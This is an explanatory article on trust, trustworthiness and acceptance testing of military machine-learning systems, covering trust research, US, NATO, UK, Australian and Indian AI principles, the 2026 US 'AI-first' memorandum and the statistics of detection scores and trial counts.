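# Trust in military machine-learning systems beyond performance metrics

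## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Armed forces usually decide whether to buy or field equipment by testing it against stated performance thresholds, such as the range at which a radar must detect an aircraft. This is called acceptance testing. Many defence organisations now want more than this from machine-learning-enabled systems, meaning military systems in which at least one function depends on a model fitted to data rather than on hand-written rules. They also ask whether people can stop the system, whether its operators know its weaknesses, and whether it behaves in line with law and declared values. People on all sides of this discussion use the word "trust", but they often mean quite different things by it.

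A machine-learning aid might mark possible vehicles in drone imagery. Engineers build it by collecting images in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles, then adjusting a model until its boxes largely match the human ones. The model then draws a box around each patch of a new image that resembles the vehicles in its training set. An analyst accepts or rejects each box, and the accepted ones go into a report on which a commander may act.

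An aid that learns to recognise lorries from images has no written description of a lorry that people can check to see where it will fail. If its training images came from a dry summer, it may miss half the vehicles in snow, and its users can find this out only by testing it in snow or using it in winter. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Its example is an image model that mislabels an unfamiliar object, an error that matters little unless the label informs a targeting decision.

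### Defining the terms

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would cause harm. An analyst who runs an image-analysis aid on last year's imagery out of curiosity is not trusting it, because no harm would follow if it failed. Researchers have never agreed on the wording of a definition. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test US military equipment, reports more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

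Much later work starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach a goal when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to an act if circumstances allow. Other researchers identify trust with the intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is also a state of mind.

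Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the box, overriding it or switching the aid off. Trust and reliance can easily differ. An analyst with four screens to watch may accept boxes she does not much trust because she lacks time to check each one. Another may trust the aid and still work by eye because loading the imagery takes longer than looking at it. Lee and See list workload, shortage of time, the effort of engaging the automation and the operator's confidence in her own skill among the factors that can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

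A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that make it reasonable to depend on, whatever anyone feels about it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre that works for the Pentagon, gives three conditions for trustworthiness. The first two are that the system, when employed correctly, dependably does its job well and dependably does nothing undesirable. The third is that the people meant to work with the system dependably employ it correctly.

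A test of the software alone will miss the condition about people. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, they raised costs without raising detection rates, and some patients did worse. Razin and Alexander point out that trustworthiness also depends on the task. The vehicle aid, running the same software, might be trustworthy for counting lorries at a depot but not for picking out one lorry to strike.

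Defining trust in terms of dependence and loss makes no claim about a machine's intentions. The definition is therefore largely unaffected by some writers' objection that the vocabulary of trust does not suit machines, which have no motives and so cannot betray anyone. That objection is fair when applied to the ordinary use of these words.

### How reliance goes wrong

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the failures of reliance their usual names. Misuse is over-reliance, which for the vehicle aid means that the analyst accepts boxes that are wrong. Disuse is under-reliance, in which the analyst rejects boxes that are right or stops looking at them. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people who still work around it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) addressed misuse and disuse for the US Army Research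 Laboratory in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

Lee and See open with civilian cases of people relying too much or too little on automation. The crew of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot on while it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, however, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of their benefit.

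Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, and to designers who set the alarm threshold without asking how rare the thing is that they want to detect. Some invented figures for the vehicle aid show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a day's flying yields 10,000 image tiles, of which 20 contain a vehicle. The aid marks 95 per cent of the tiles with vehicles and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the empty ones. It will then mark 19 tiles with real vehicles and about 200 tiles of rock, shadow and shed, so fewer than one mark in eleven is right. In general, if a share *p* of tiles contains a vehicle, and the aid has detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of marks that are right is

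*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This share falls as vehicles become rarer, even though *s* and *f*, the figures a test report would normally give, stay the same. An analyst who learns from experience that most marks are wrong will start to skip them, including some of the 19 correct ones. She is right to doubt any single mark, but if she ignores them all, she loses the correct ones too.

### Calibrated trust

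Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. In their terms, resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole.

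Specificity matters a great deal for machine learning. Suppose the aid finds nine in ten vehicles on clear days and four in ten in snow. If it snows one day in ten, the aid finds 85 per cent on average. An analyst who expects 85 per cent every day will be right over the year as a whole but will badly overestimate the aid on snowy days, when a missed vehicle may matter just as much.

Nobody should therefore try to maximise trust. Razin and Alexander make this point against vendors, who have a commercial interest in doing so. They also dispute the common belief that a more transparent or explainable system earns more trust. Seeing accurately how a poor system works ought to lower trust in it, and some experiments have found that explanations add to workload or encourage over-reliance. Tate objects to the slogan of "building in" trust for similar reasons. Designers can make a system more trustworthy,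 but appropriate reliance also depends on training and familiarity, which come after design.

A trusting temperament apparently does not cause over-reliance. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. This is one experiment, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it suggests that selecting sceptical operators would be a poor substitute for telling operators when the automation fails.

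Lee and See group the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). They argue that trust resting on only one of these tends to be fragile, while trust resting on several can survive a period of poor performance. This is the main theoretical reason for looking beyond performance metrics, but its support is limited because the studies they cite for it concern trust between people, partly in close personal relationships, and applying them to an analyst and an image model is an extrapolation. Durable trust can also be misplaced, since an analyst who approves of the aid's purpose may keep trusting it after its performance has dropped.

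### Whose trust, and in what

Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, divide trust by its object. They write about AI in military decision-making generally, but their five "trust points" fit the vehicle aid well enough:

- Deployment trust concerns the purpose. Should anyone use a model to look for vehicles in this operation at all? Society, the armed service and the individual analyst each have to accept it.
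- Data trust concerns the inputs, here the training images and the live drone feed, which an adversary may try to corrupt.
- Process trust concerns how the system turns data into boxes, and how the people around it prepare the data and handle the results.
- Output trust concerns the boxes themselves.
- Organisational ecosystem trust concerns the headquarters that receives the boxes: its structure, its checks, and who may decide what.

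Balis and O'Neill call these points of trust multiplicative, so zero trust at any one of them makes the whole zero. They give no units or measurements, and the claim is best read as a warning. If staff believe that an enemy has tampered with the feed, good test results last month will not persuade them to use today's output. When trust is above zero at every point, they allow more trust at one to compensate partly for less at another. Because neural networks are hard to inspect, Balis and O'Neill advise against relying too heavily on process trust and recommend strengthening the other points.

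They also describe transitive trust, which people extend to a machine because they trust someone connected with it. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. A paratrooper might reasonably find this convincing because it gives the supervisor a strong reason to be careful, but one safe landing would tell a tester almost nothing about the failure rate.

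The people who must accept a system therefore need different evidence. The analyst needs to understand what the aid is for and when she can expect it to work. Razin and Alexander think it is less important for her to know exactly how it works. The engineer who tests the aid during development needs to understand the algorithm in much more detail than she does. The commander is responsible for the decision to use the aid and, according to Tate, needs grounds for authorising it in particular circumstances. Tate says the aim is for the public to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Razin and Alexander add that the public may care more about bias and fairness than an operator in the middle of a mission would.

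Most large Western operations involve a coalition, and Balis and O'Neill note that partners may disagree about which military uses of AI are acceptable. They want governments to explain their uses and safeguards to allies without telling adversaries how to neutralise the system. These aims conflict, because the list of conditions in which the vehicle aid fails, which the analyst needs most, would also help an enemy hide vehicles. Allies and the public will probably have to trust someone else's assurances about part of the evidence.

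### Justified confidence

US defence writers use the term "justified confidence" for confidence that rests on evidence a third party could inspect. The National Academies committee says the older habit of trust is no longer enough. Air Force units trust a new aircraft from the start because the test community has earned that trust over some 70 years with a standard sequence of flight tests. But the committee found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing AI. The few examples it knew of, such as Project Maven, a US programme that applies machine learning to drone imagery, were additions to systems already in service.

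The committee proposes a degree of certainty, based on direct evidence from design and operational tests, rather than a yes or no. What counts as enough evidence depends on the decision. Testers set the conditions for releasing a system to the field. Users care less about results from curated trials than about how the system performs on operations and what happens when it degrades. The committee adds that users continually adjust their confidence in the system. Officials who approve an AI-enabled weapon want to know its expected behaviour, its boundary conditions, and how it might fail and with what consequences.

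The committee recommends Tate's vocabulary, in which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, similarly describes assurance as a compelling case for trustworthiness. A system can be trustworthy without being assured, which Tate compares to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

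The committee expects that continued high performance on low-risk tasks will give users more confidence when they face high-risk ones. This is a plausible prediction of how users will feel, but the earlier performance does little to justify their confidence. A year of accurately counting lorries in a friendly depot is weak evidence that a system can find camouflaged ones near a front line.

### Measuring trust by counting agreement

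In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way. Typically, an experimenter varies the AI's performance and counts how often people follow its advice. For the vehicle aid, that count would not distinguish between an analyst who accepts a box because she trusts the aid, one who has looked and seen a lorry, and one who is in a hurry. If acceptance falls when the aid gets worse, reliance has adjusted, but the count does not show why it adjusted or whether it would do so again under pressure.

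Their larger complaint is that calibration presupposes fixed goals, known options and a correct answer against which to judge the advice. They grant that it suits well-defined problems. Deciding whether a tile contains a vehicle is one, at least when someone can check the answer later. The commander's choice to act on the sighting, wait or move the drone elsewhere is mostly not well defined, and even an analyst with perfectly calibrated trust in the boxes would not know from that alone which option is right.

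This is a position paper with no new data, and a defence official might reply that operators' conduct is what gets people killed, so conduct is the right thing to measure. That seems correct for many purposes. But measuring conduct shows only how operators rely on the system under the conditions of the experiment, and the official should not present the result as proof that they trust the system for good reasons.

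### Four grounds for trust

Tate's conditions lead to four grounds on which someone might reasonably depend on a machine-learning-enabled system. Test performance helps show whether the vehicle aid does its job well. Governability, the capacity of people or safeguards to notice unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system, limits the harm when the aid marks things it should not. Operators' knowledge of the system's deficiencies helps them use it correctly, as with the analyst who knows about the snow. Ethically consistent conduct keeps to law, rules of engagement and declared values, and treats morally alike cases alike. An aid would fail on that ground, however good its average score, if it marked a farmer's pickup as a military vehicle in one village and ignored the same pickup in the next.

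## How defence organisations define trustworthy AI

Several defence ministries have published principles for AI since 2019, and these are the nearest thing to an official definition of a trustworthy military system. All of them include reliability and refer in some way to law, ethics or fairness, and most include some means of human control. They differ much more on what operators should know and on whether compliance is mandatory.

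### The five US principles

The earliest of these texts is the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, spent a year on it, holding public listening sessions, running practical exercises with officials and meeting a working group that included partner countries. One of its stated aims was to build trust, so that people inside the Defense Department would be confident enough in AI to adopt it and people outside would be confident in how the department used it.

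The Secretary of Defense adopted a revised version on 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed it in a memorandum of 26 May from Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary. The five principles are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
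- Traceable: "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how engineers developed it and of how to operate it, with methods and data sources that someone can audit.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service.
- Governable: the system does its intended job, and there is a way to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour.

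Some of the department's seemingly small revisions matter. The board had wanted "technical experts" to understand the system. In the adopted text, this applies to "relevant personnel", which can include the analyst who uses the vehicle aid as well as the engineers who built it. This is the closest the five principles come to requiring that operators know a system's weaknesses, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how much the analyst should know.

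The board had also wanted testers to examine a system's "robustness", but the department replaced this with "effectiveness". The vehicle aid is effective if it finds nine in ten vehicles on clear days, and robust if it still finds most of them in bad weather. A programme could satisfy the adopted wording by defining the aid's use as clear-weather imagery and testing it only on that. This would be honest, but it would not protect anyone if a unit then used the aid in bad winter weather.

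A third change was the department's omission of the word "outcomes" from the board's statement that people should remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as for their use. Most officers would probably take responsibility for using a system to include responsibility for what follows, but the board's wording makes it harder to argue that nobody is responsible for the result if everyone followed the procedure.

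The board acknowledged that some principles may override others depending on the context. This is sensible, but it means that people cannot settle a dispute using the five principles alone. For example, storing every image that the vehicle aid processes would make it more traceable, but might make it too slow or too heavy for a small drone.

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Pentagon should adapt most of its AI vocabulary to that of NIST, the US standards institute, and keep only "responsible" and "traceable" as military terms. "Equitable" would become "managing bias", and "governable" would become "safe". A common vocabulary would help companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. However, "safe" is a looser term than "governable". The vehicle aid might be safe because it rarely makes a serious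 mistake, even if nobody could switch it off when it did.

### The six tenets and "Warfighter Trust"

The principles describe what the department's AI should be like. Hicks's memorandum added six "foundational tenets" on how the department would achieve this, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the workforce, and cooperation with allies, industry and academia. The principles apply to all the department's AI, of any scale, so they cover payroll tools as well as targeting aids.

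"Warfighter Trust" is the tenet that concerns operators most directly. It commits the department to education and training, and to a framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that must include "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". Hicks did not explain these terms further, but it is fairly clear what each would involve for the vehicle aid.

Education and training would teach the analyst what the aid does and when to doubt it. The tenet does not specify what operators should learn, so either a course on how neural networks work or an afternoon reviewing the aid's failures in snow would satisfy it, though the afternoon would probably help her more.

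Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits the job. A detection aid could pass verification by reaching the required detection rate on an agreed set of images, but fail validation because those images look nothing like the places where the unit using it operates.

Real-time monitoring means watching a system's inputs and outputs while people are using it. If the images fed to a vehicle-detection aid turn mostly white, or the aid suddenly draws half as many boxes an hour, someone should ask whether it is still operating in the conditions testers approved it for. Monitoring alone cannot settle this, since there might just be half as many vehicles.

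A confidence metric is a score the software attaches to each box. It is useful if the scores match how often the software is right, so that about nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 contain a vehicle. Engineers can check this against test images, but scores that are accurate in summer may be badly wrong in snow, when the analyst most needs them.

The analyst can report to the engineers the boxes she sees are wrong, but not the vehicles that both she and the aid missed. Engineers who rely on user feedback alone will therefore tend to overestimate how many vehicles the aid finds. They also need a separate sample of images that people have searched carefully without the aid.

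These measures are all sensible, and most of them produce evidence that a third party could inspect. The tenet's aim is more doubtful, because Hicks wanted to "ensure warfighter trust" and good training will sometimes lower that trust. The tenet's closing call for "trusted and trustworthy" systems partly meets this objection.

The Department of Defense had a practical reason for wanting trust. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a short public summary, quotes Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, as saying that AI systems "only work when they are based in trust". In June 2022, after the October 2021 deadline set in her own memorandum, Hicks signed the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan with 64 lines of effort for carrying out the tenets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office,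 reports that the Pathway presents responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed adoption. Overcoming hesitancy is desirable only where people have no good reason to hesitate.

### NATO, Britain, Australia and India

NATO defence ministers agreed six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list closely resembles the US one. Its main addition is lawfulness, which refers to international humanitarian law and human rights law. The US principles do not list law separately because, as Hicks described them, they build on legal frameworks that already bind the department. NATO's reliability principle keeps the word "robustness", which the Pentagon had dropped. None of the six principles mentions training the people who will use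 a system.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept the six principles. The revision puts more emphasis on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and on building up testing, evaluation, verification and validation across the alliance. The emphasis on testing matters more for trust between allies. A Dutch officer who receives boxes from another member's vehicle-detection aid would learn much more from test results that both countries accept than from knowing that both endorsed the same principles.

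Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It has no separate principle of governability, but it covers human control under responsibility, which calls for clearly defined means of exercising that control throughout a system's life. Under "understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand both the system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so. This is more demanding than the US wording on traceability, since an analyst might know how engineers trained the vehicle aid without knowing why it put a box round a particular shed.

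The ministry turned this policy into internal rules in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Its first part is a directive that people across the ministry and the armed forces must follow, and it includes an assurance procedure. "Dependable" is a better word than "trusted" here because it describes a quality the system must have.

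Australia's defence scientists contributed *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published by Kate Devitt and three colleagues in 2021. The report addresses five questions about an AI system: who is responsible for it, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record what it does. It includes a checklist, a risk matrix and a more detailed plan for riskier projects. Developers use the checklist to explain how a system will work with its human operators, but it has no direct question about training.

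Devitt and her colleagues divide trust into competence and integrity. The vehicle aid's competence is easy to measure, since testers can count the vehicles it finds. Integrity covers motives, honesty and character, which a detection model does not have, so it applies better to the company that built the aid and the officials who approved it. An analyst has good reason to care whether they reported the failures they found. The Australian report is research and does not set government policy.

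India's armed forces received a framework in October 2024 for evaluating trustworthy AI under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. This list looks more civilian than the others. The headings suit an evaluator deciding what to measure in a model, but they leave less room for the commander who may need to stop the system or the operator who has to learn its faults.

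The table below compares the wording of the principles and headings themselves. "Partly" means a text comes close to a ground for trust without naming it.

| Text | Performance | Governability | Operator training | Ethical conduct | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Innovation Board proposal, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, advice only |
| US five principles, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly (understanding) | Yes | Department policy, set by memorandum |
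| US six tenets, 2021 | Yes | Partly (monitoring) | Yes | Partly (through the principles) | Memorandum, not an instruction |
| NATO principles, 2021, kept in 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Political commitment by members |
| UK policy, 2022 | Yes | Partly (human control) | Partly (understanding) | Yes | Ministry policy |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within defence |
| Australian method, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Partly (work with operators) | Yes | No, research report |
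| Indian framework, 2024 | Yes | Partly (safety) | No | Partly (fairness, privacy) | Guidelines |

Operator training gets the least emphasis in these texts, although an operator who does not know when the vehicle aid fails cannot make much use of the other safeguards. For example, she will not use the off switch if nothing looks wrong to her.

In US practice, a memorandum from the deputy secretary has real authority but ranks below a formal instruction. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the tenets as "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and said the department has signalled that people should implement them.

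The United States has a firmer rule for weapons. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, is meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the 2023 version also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A system that only marks objects in drone imagery for an analyst is not a weapon, so it would probably not need this review, even if a commander later ordered a strike on an object it had marked.

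### The January 2026 memorandum

US policy changed direction in January 2026. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on 9 January, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main memorandum (Department of War, 2026) orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

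Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that in a race "speed wins". He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, but he seems to use the word roughly as AI researchers usually do, to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intended.

His argument has some merit. Analysts without the vehicle aid also miss vehicles, and they keep missing them while testing continues. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the imagery in a year, and analysts would find 600 alone and 800 with the aid. A year's delay would then leave 200 more vehicles undetected, some of which may be carrying rockets. Officials who hold back a system seldom have to answer for these missed vehicles, so they may well be too cautious.

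But the figure of 800 needs evidence to support it. Without a test in realistic conditions, nobody knows whether the aid would raise the number of sightings or lower it by drawing the analysts' attention to the wrong places. Comparing the risk of delay with the risk of failure therefore requires at least some of the evidence that would be lost by rushing. Missed targets and mistaken strikes are also different kinds of error, so finding 200 more lorries does not obviously make up for a strike on a farmer's pickup.

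The argument is also much stronger for some systems than for others. One of the memorandum's seven leading projects gives three million staff access to commercial AI models. If a model drafts a poor memo, someone can rewrite it, and the department has learned something with little harm done. Another project develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth applies the same comparison of risks to both projects.

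Several of his orders affect the evidence for trust. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Each new model may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, so earlier test results and operators' experience lose some of their value. If a full set of tests takes two months, troops will always be using a model that nobody has fully tested. Testers can avoid this if they can automate most of their work and rerun it overnight, so the speed of testing matters at least as much as the speed of fielding.

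Hegseth also wants to "eliminate blockers" to a list that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of ranges or data, which testers would welcome, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker. The second reading has some support, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles and six tenets are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them too.

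The memorandum's measures of success are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor measure because it would be high even if analysts accepted every box without checking it. Mission impact is better, provided that someone later checks which boxes were right.

In a section on "Responsible AI", Hegseth promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and wants models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. These orders concern what a model will say and what its supplier may forbid. They do not mention disengaging a faulty system or teaching operators about its limits, which the older texts had begun to address.

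Part of this later appeared in contract requirements. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance from October 2026 that calls for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. "Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty, which somewhat resembles the confidence metrics of 2021 and would help operators if models did it accurately.

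Supporters of the older approach also want speed. Owen Daniels of CSET, in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), argues that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He and Hegseth appear to disagree about the factual question of whether careful testing does more harm by delaying useful systems than good by preventing failures and rejection by users. The answer surely varies by system, and Hegseth's memorandum gives no figures that would settle it for any.

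### Which US texts remain in force

As of December 2026, the five principles, the six tenets and the Pathway all appear to remain in force. Hegseth did not revoke them in January, but he ordered the chief digital and AI officer to make existing AI policy consistent with his memorandum, which leaves room to rewrite them. Nine months later, GAO still treated all three as current guidance, alongside the January strategy.

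Programmes have followed the tenets unevenly. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts, according to a Military Times report on the GAO review. The working council that coordinates these efforts did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and in February 2026 the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is best regarded as current but due for revision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. That period ended on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have been made public, although the department could have issued one quietly. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the same memorandum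 rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security.

In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed the chief digital and AI officer, whose office is in charge of this work, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The officer had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. The stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The new name follows a September executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

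The name change does not seem to have altered any of the rules. Existing programmes and contract competitions continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In guidance to its personnel, the Marine Corps said that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one and that the requirements for responsible use have not changed, according to Military.com, as cited by The Vanguard USA.

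## What acceptance testing measures and what a pass shows

The Pentagon decides whether to field a system largely by testing it. A pass shows that one version of the system met officials' written thresholds in conditions that testers chose. How well a pass predicts performance in a winter war, against an enemy who wants the system to fail, depends on how well the testers chose those conditions, how many trials they ran and whether anyone has changed the system since.

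### From requirement to fielding

The process begins with a requirement. The vehicle aid, for example, might be required to mark at least 90 per cent of the vehicles in drone imagery and no more than 5 per cent of other objects. The rules for writing requirements changed on 15 January 2026, when the new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

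Such a requirement leaves open, for example, whether the 90 per cent covers only vehicles in open ground or also those under trees. Testers measure the system against what the requirement specifies, so a vague threshold can make the test easy to pass.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the main kinds of test. Contractors and government testers run developmental tests, which give engineers feedback on a design before production or deployment. Government testers run operational tests, which evaluate whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. A system is suitable, roughly, if troops can use it and keep it working with the support they will actually have. Systems configured for combat also go through live-fire tests, which assess how well they survive attack and destroy targets.

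Two Department of Defense documents adapt these tests to AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that the armed forces must follow in operational and live-fire testing. It focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers fit a model to labelled examples, as they did with the vehicle aid. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to achieve a goal. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the people who test systems during development.

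The guidebook also summarises test frameworks from the chief digital and AI officer's office. These cover the model alone, its integration with other equipment, its fit with human users, and the behaviour of the whole system on realistic missions. To test the model, engineers run the vehicle aid on images set aside for testing and count its mistakes. Integration tests check that it still works when connected to a real camera, a radio link and an analyst's screen.

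Components that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined. For instance, the aid may fail if it has only processed uncompressed images and the drone compresses its video before sending it. The frameworks therefore recommend adding components gradually and testing after each addition. Engineers may also compress the model to fit a smaller computer, and under the manual, testers should consider how this affects performance. A pass for the full model on a workstation does not show that a smaller version would pass on a drone.

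The manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers fit the model to a training set, adjust its settings on a validation set, and measure the finished model on a test set that they share with the testers. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no images with the other three. They withhold it because a model can do well on images used in its development without having learned anything that helps with new ones. The independent set must resemble real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

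The manual requires operational testers to consider not only performance but also the five ethical principles and whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it misbehaves. On paper, US acceptance testing therefore already covers some of the other grounds for trust. But the manual refers testers to a separate toolkit for the details of the principles, and it is much easier to write a pass mark for the share of vehicles a system finds than for traceability.

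### What the scores mean

Suppose the aid examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles. It marks 90 of the vehicles and 495 of the other 9,900 objects. Four common scores describe this result:

- Recall is the share of real vehicles that the aid marks, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it marks, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5 per cent.
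- Precision is the share of its marks that are right, here 90 out of 585, or about 15 per cent.
- Accuracy is the share of all objects that it classifies correctly, here 9,495 out of 10,000, or about 95 per cent.

The aid has just met its requirement, yet more than five in six of its marks are wrong. If half of the 10,000 objects were vehicles, the same aid would look excellent:

| | 1% of objects are vehicles | 50% of objects are vehicles |
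|---|---|---|
| Vehicles present | 100 | 5,000 |
| Vehicles marked (recall 90%) | 90 | 4,500 |
| Other objects marked (false-alarm rate 5%) | 495 | 250 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of an aid that marks nothing | 99% | 50% |

Testers fill a test set with vehicles because they cannot measure recall reliably from a handful. But the precision they report holds only where vehicles are about as common as in the test set. If a commander uses an aid with a reported precision of 95 per cent to search an almost empty valley, only 15 per cent of its detections there could be real vehicles.

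Accuracy is a poor measure when vehicles are rare. As the last row of the table shows, an aid that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate in the valley, which is more accurate than the real aid.

Under the manual, a test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and programmes should add others that suit the mission. For a detection aid, these should include the false-alarm rate. A commander's staff can use the recall, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common vehicles are in a new area to work out the precision to expect there, as long as the objects are about as hard to classify as those in the test.

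Even correct figures for the model may not predict how useful it is. The National Academies committee points out that users will judge an AI capability against how the system performed before it had AI. In a test that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021, AI alone reached 44 per cent precision and human analysts about 85 per cent. When the AI told analysts where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. These are an official's round numbers, and they may not all measure exactly the same thing. Still, the AI would have failed a test that required 80 per cent precision from the model alone, even though it apparently helped analysts a great deal.

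### How many trials are enough

Some failures are so serious that testers want to see none, such as the vehicle aid marking an ambulance as a military vehicle. Let *p* be the highest rate of such failures that officials will tolerate, and suppose the aid's true rate is exactly *p*. Its chance of getting through one trial without such a failure is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

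Testers want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that an unacceptable aid will rarely slip through. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
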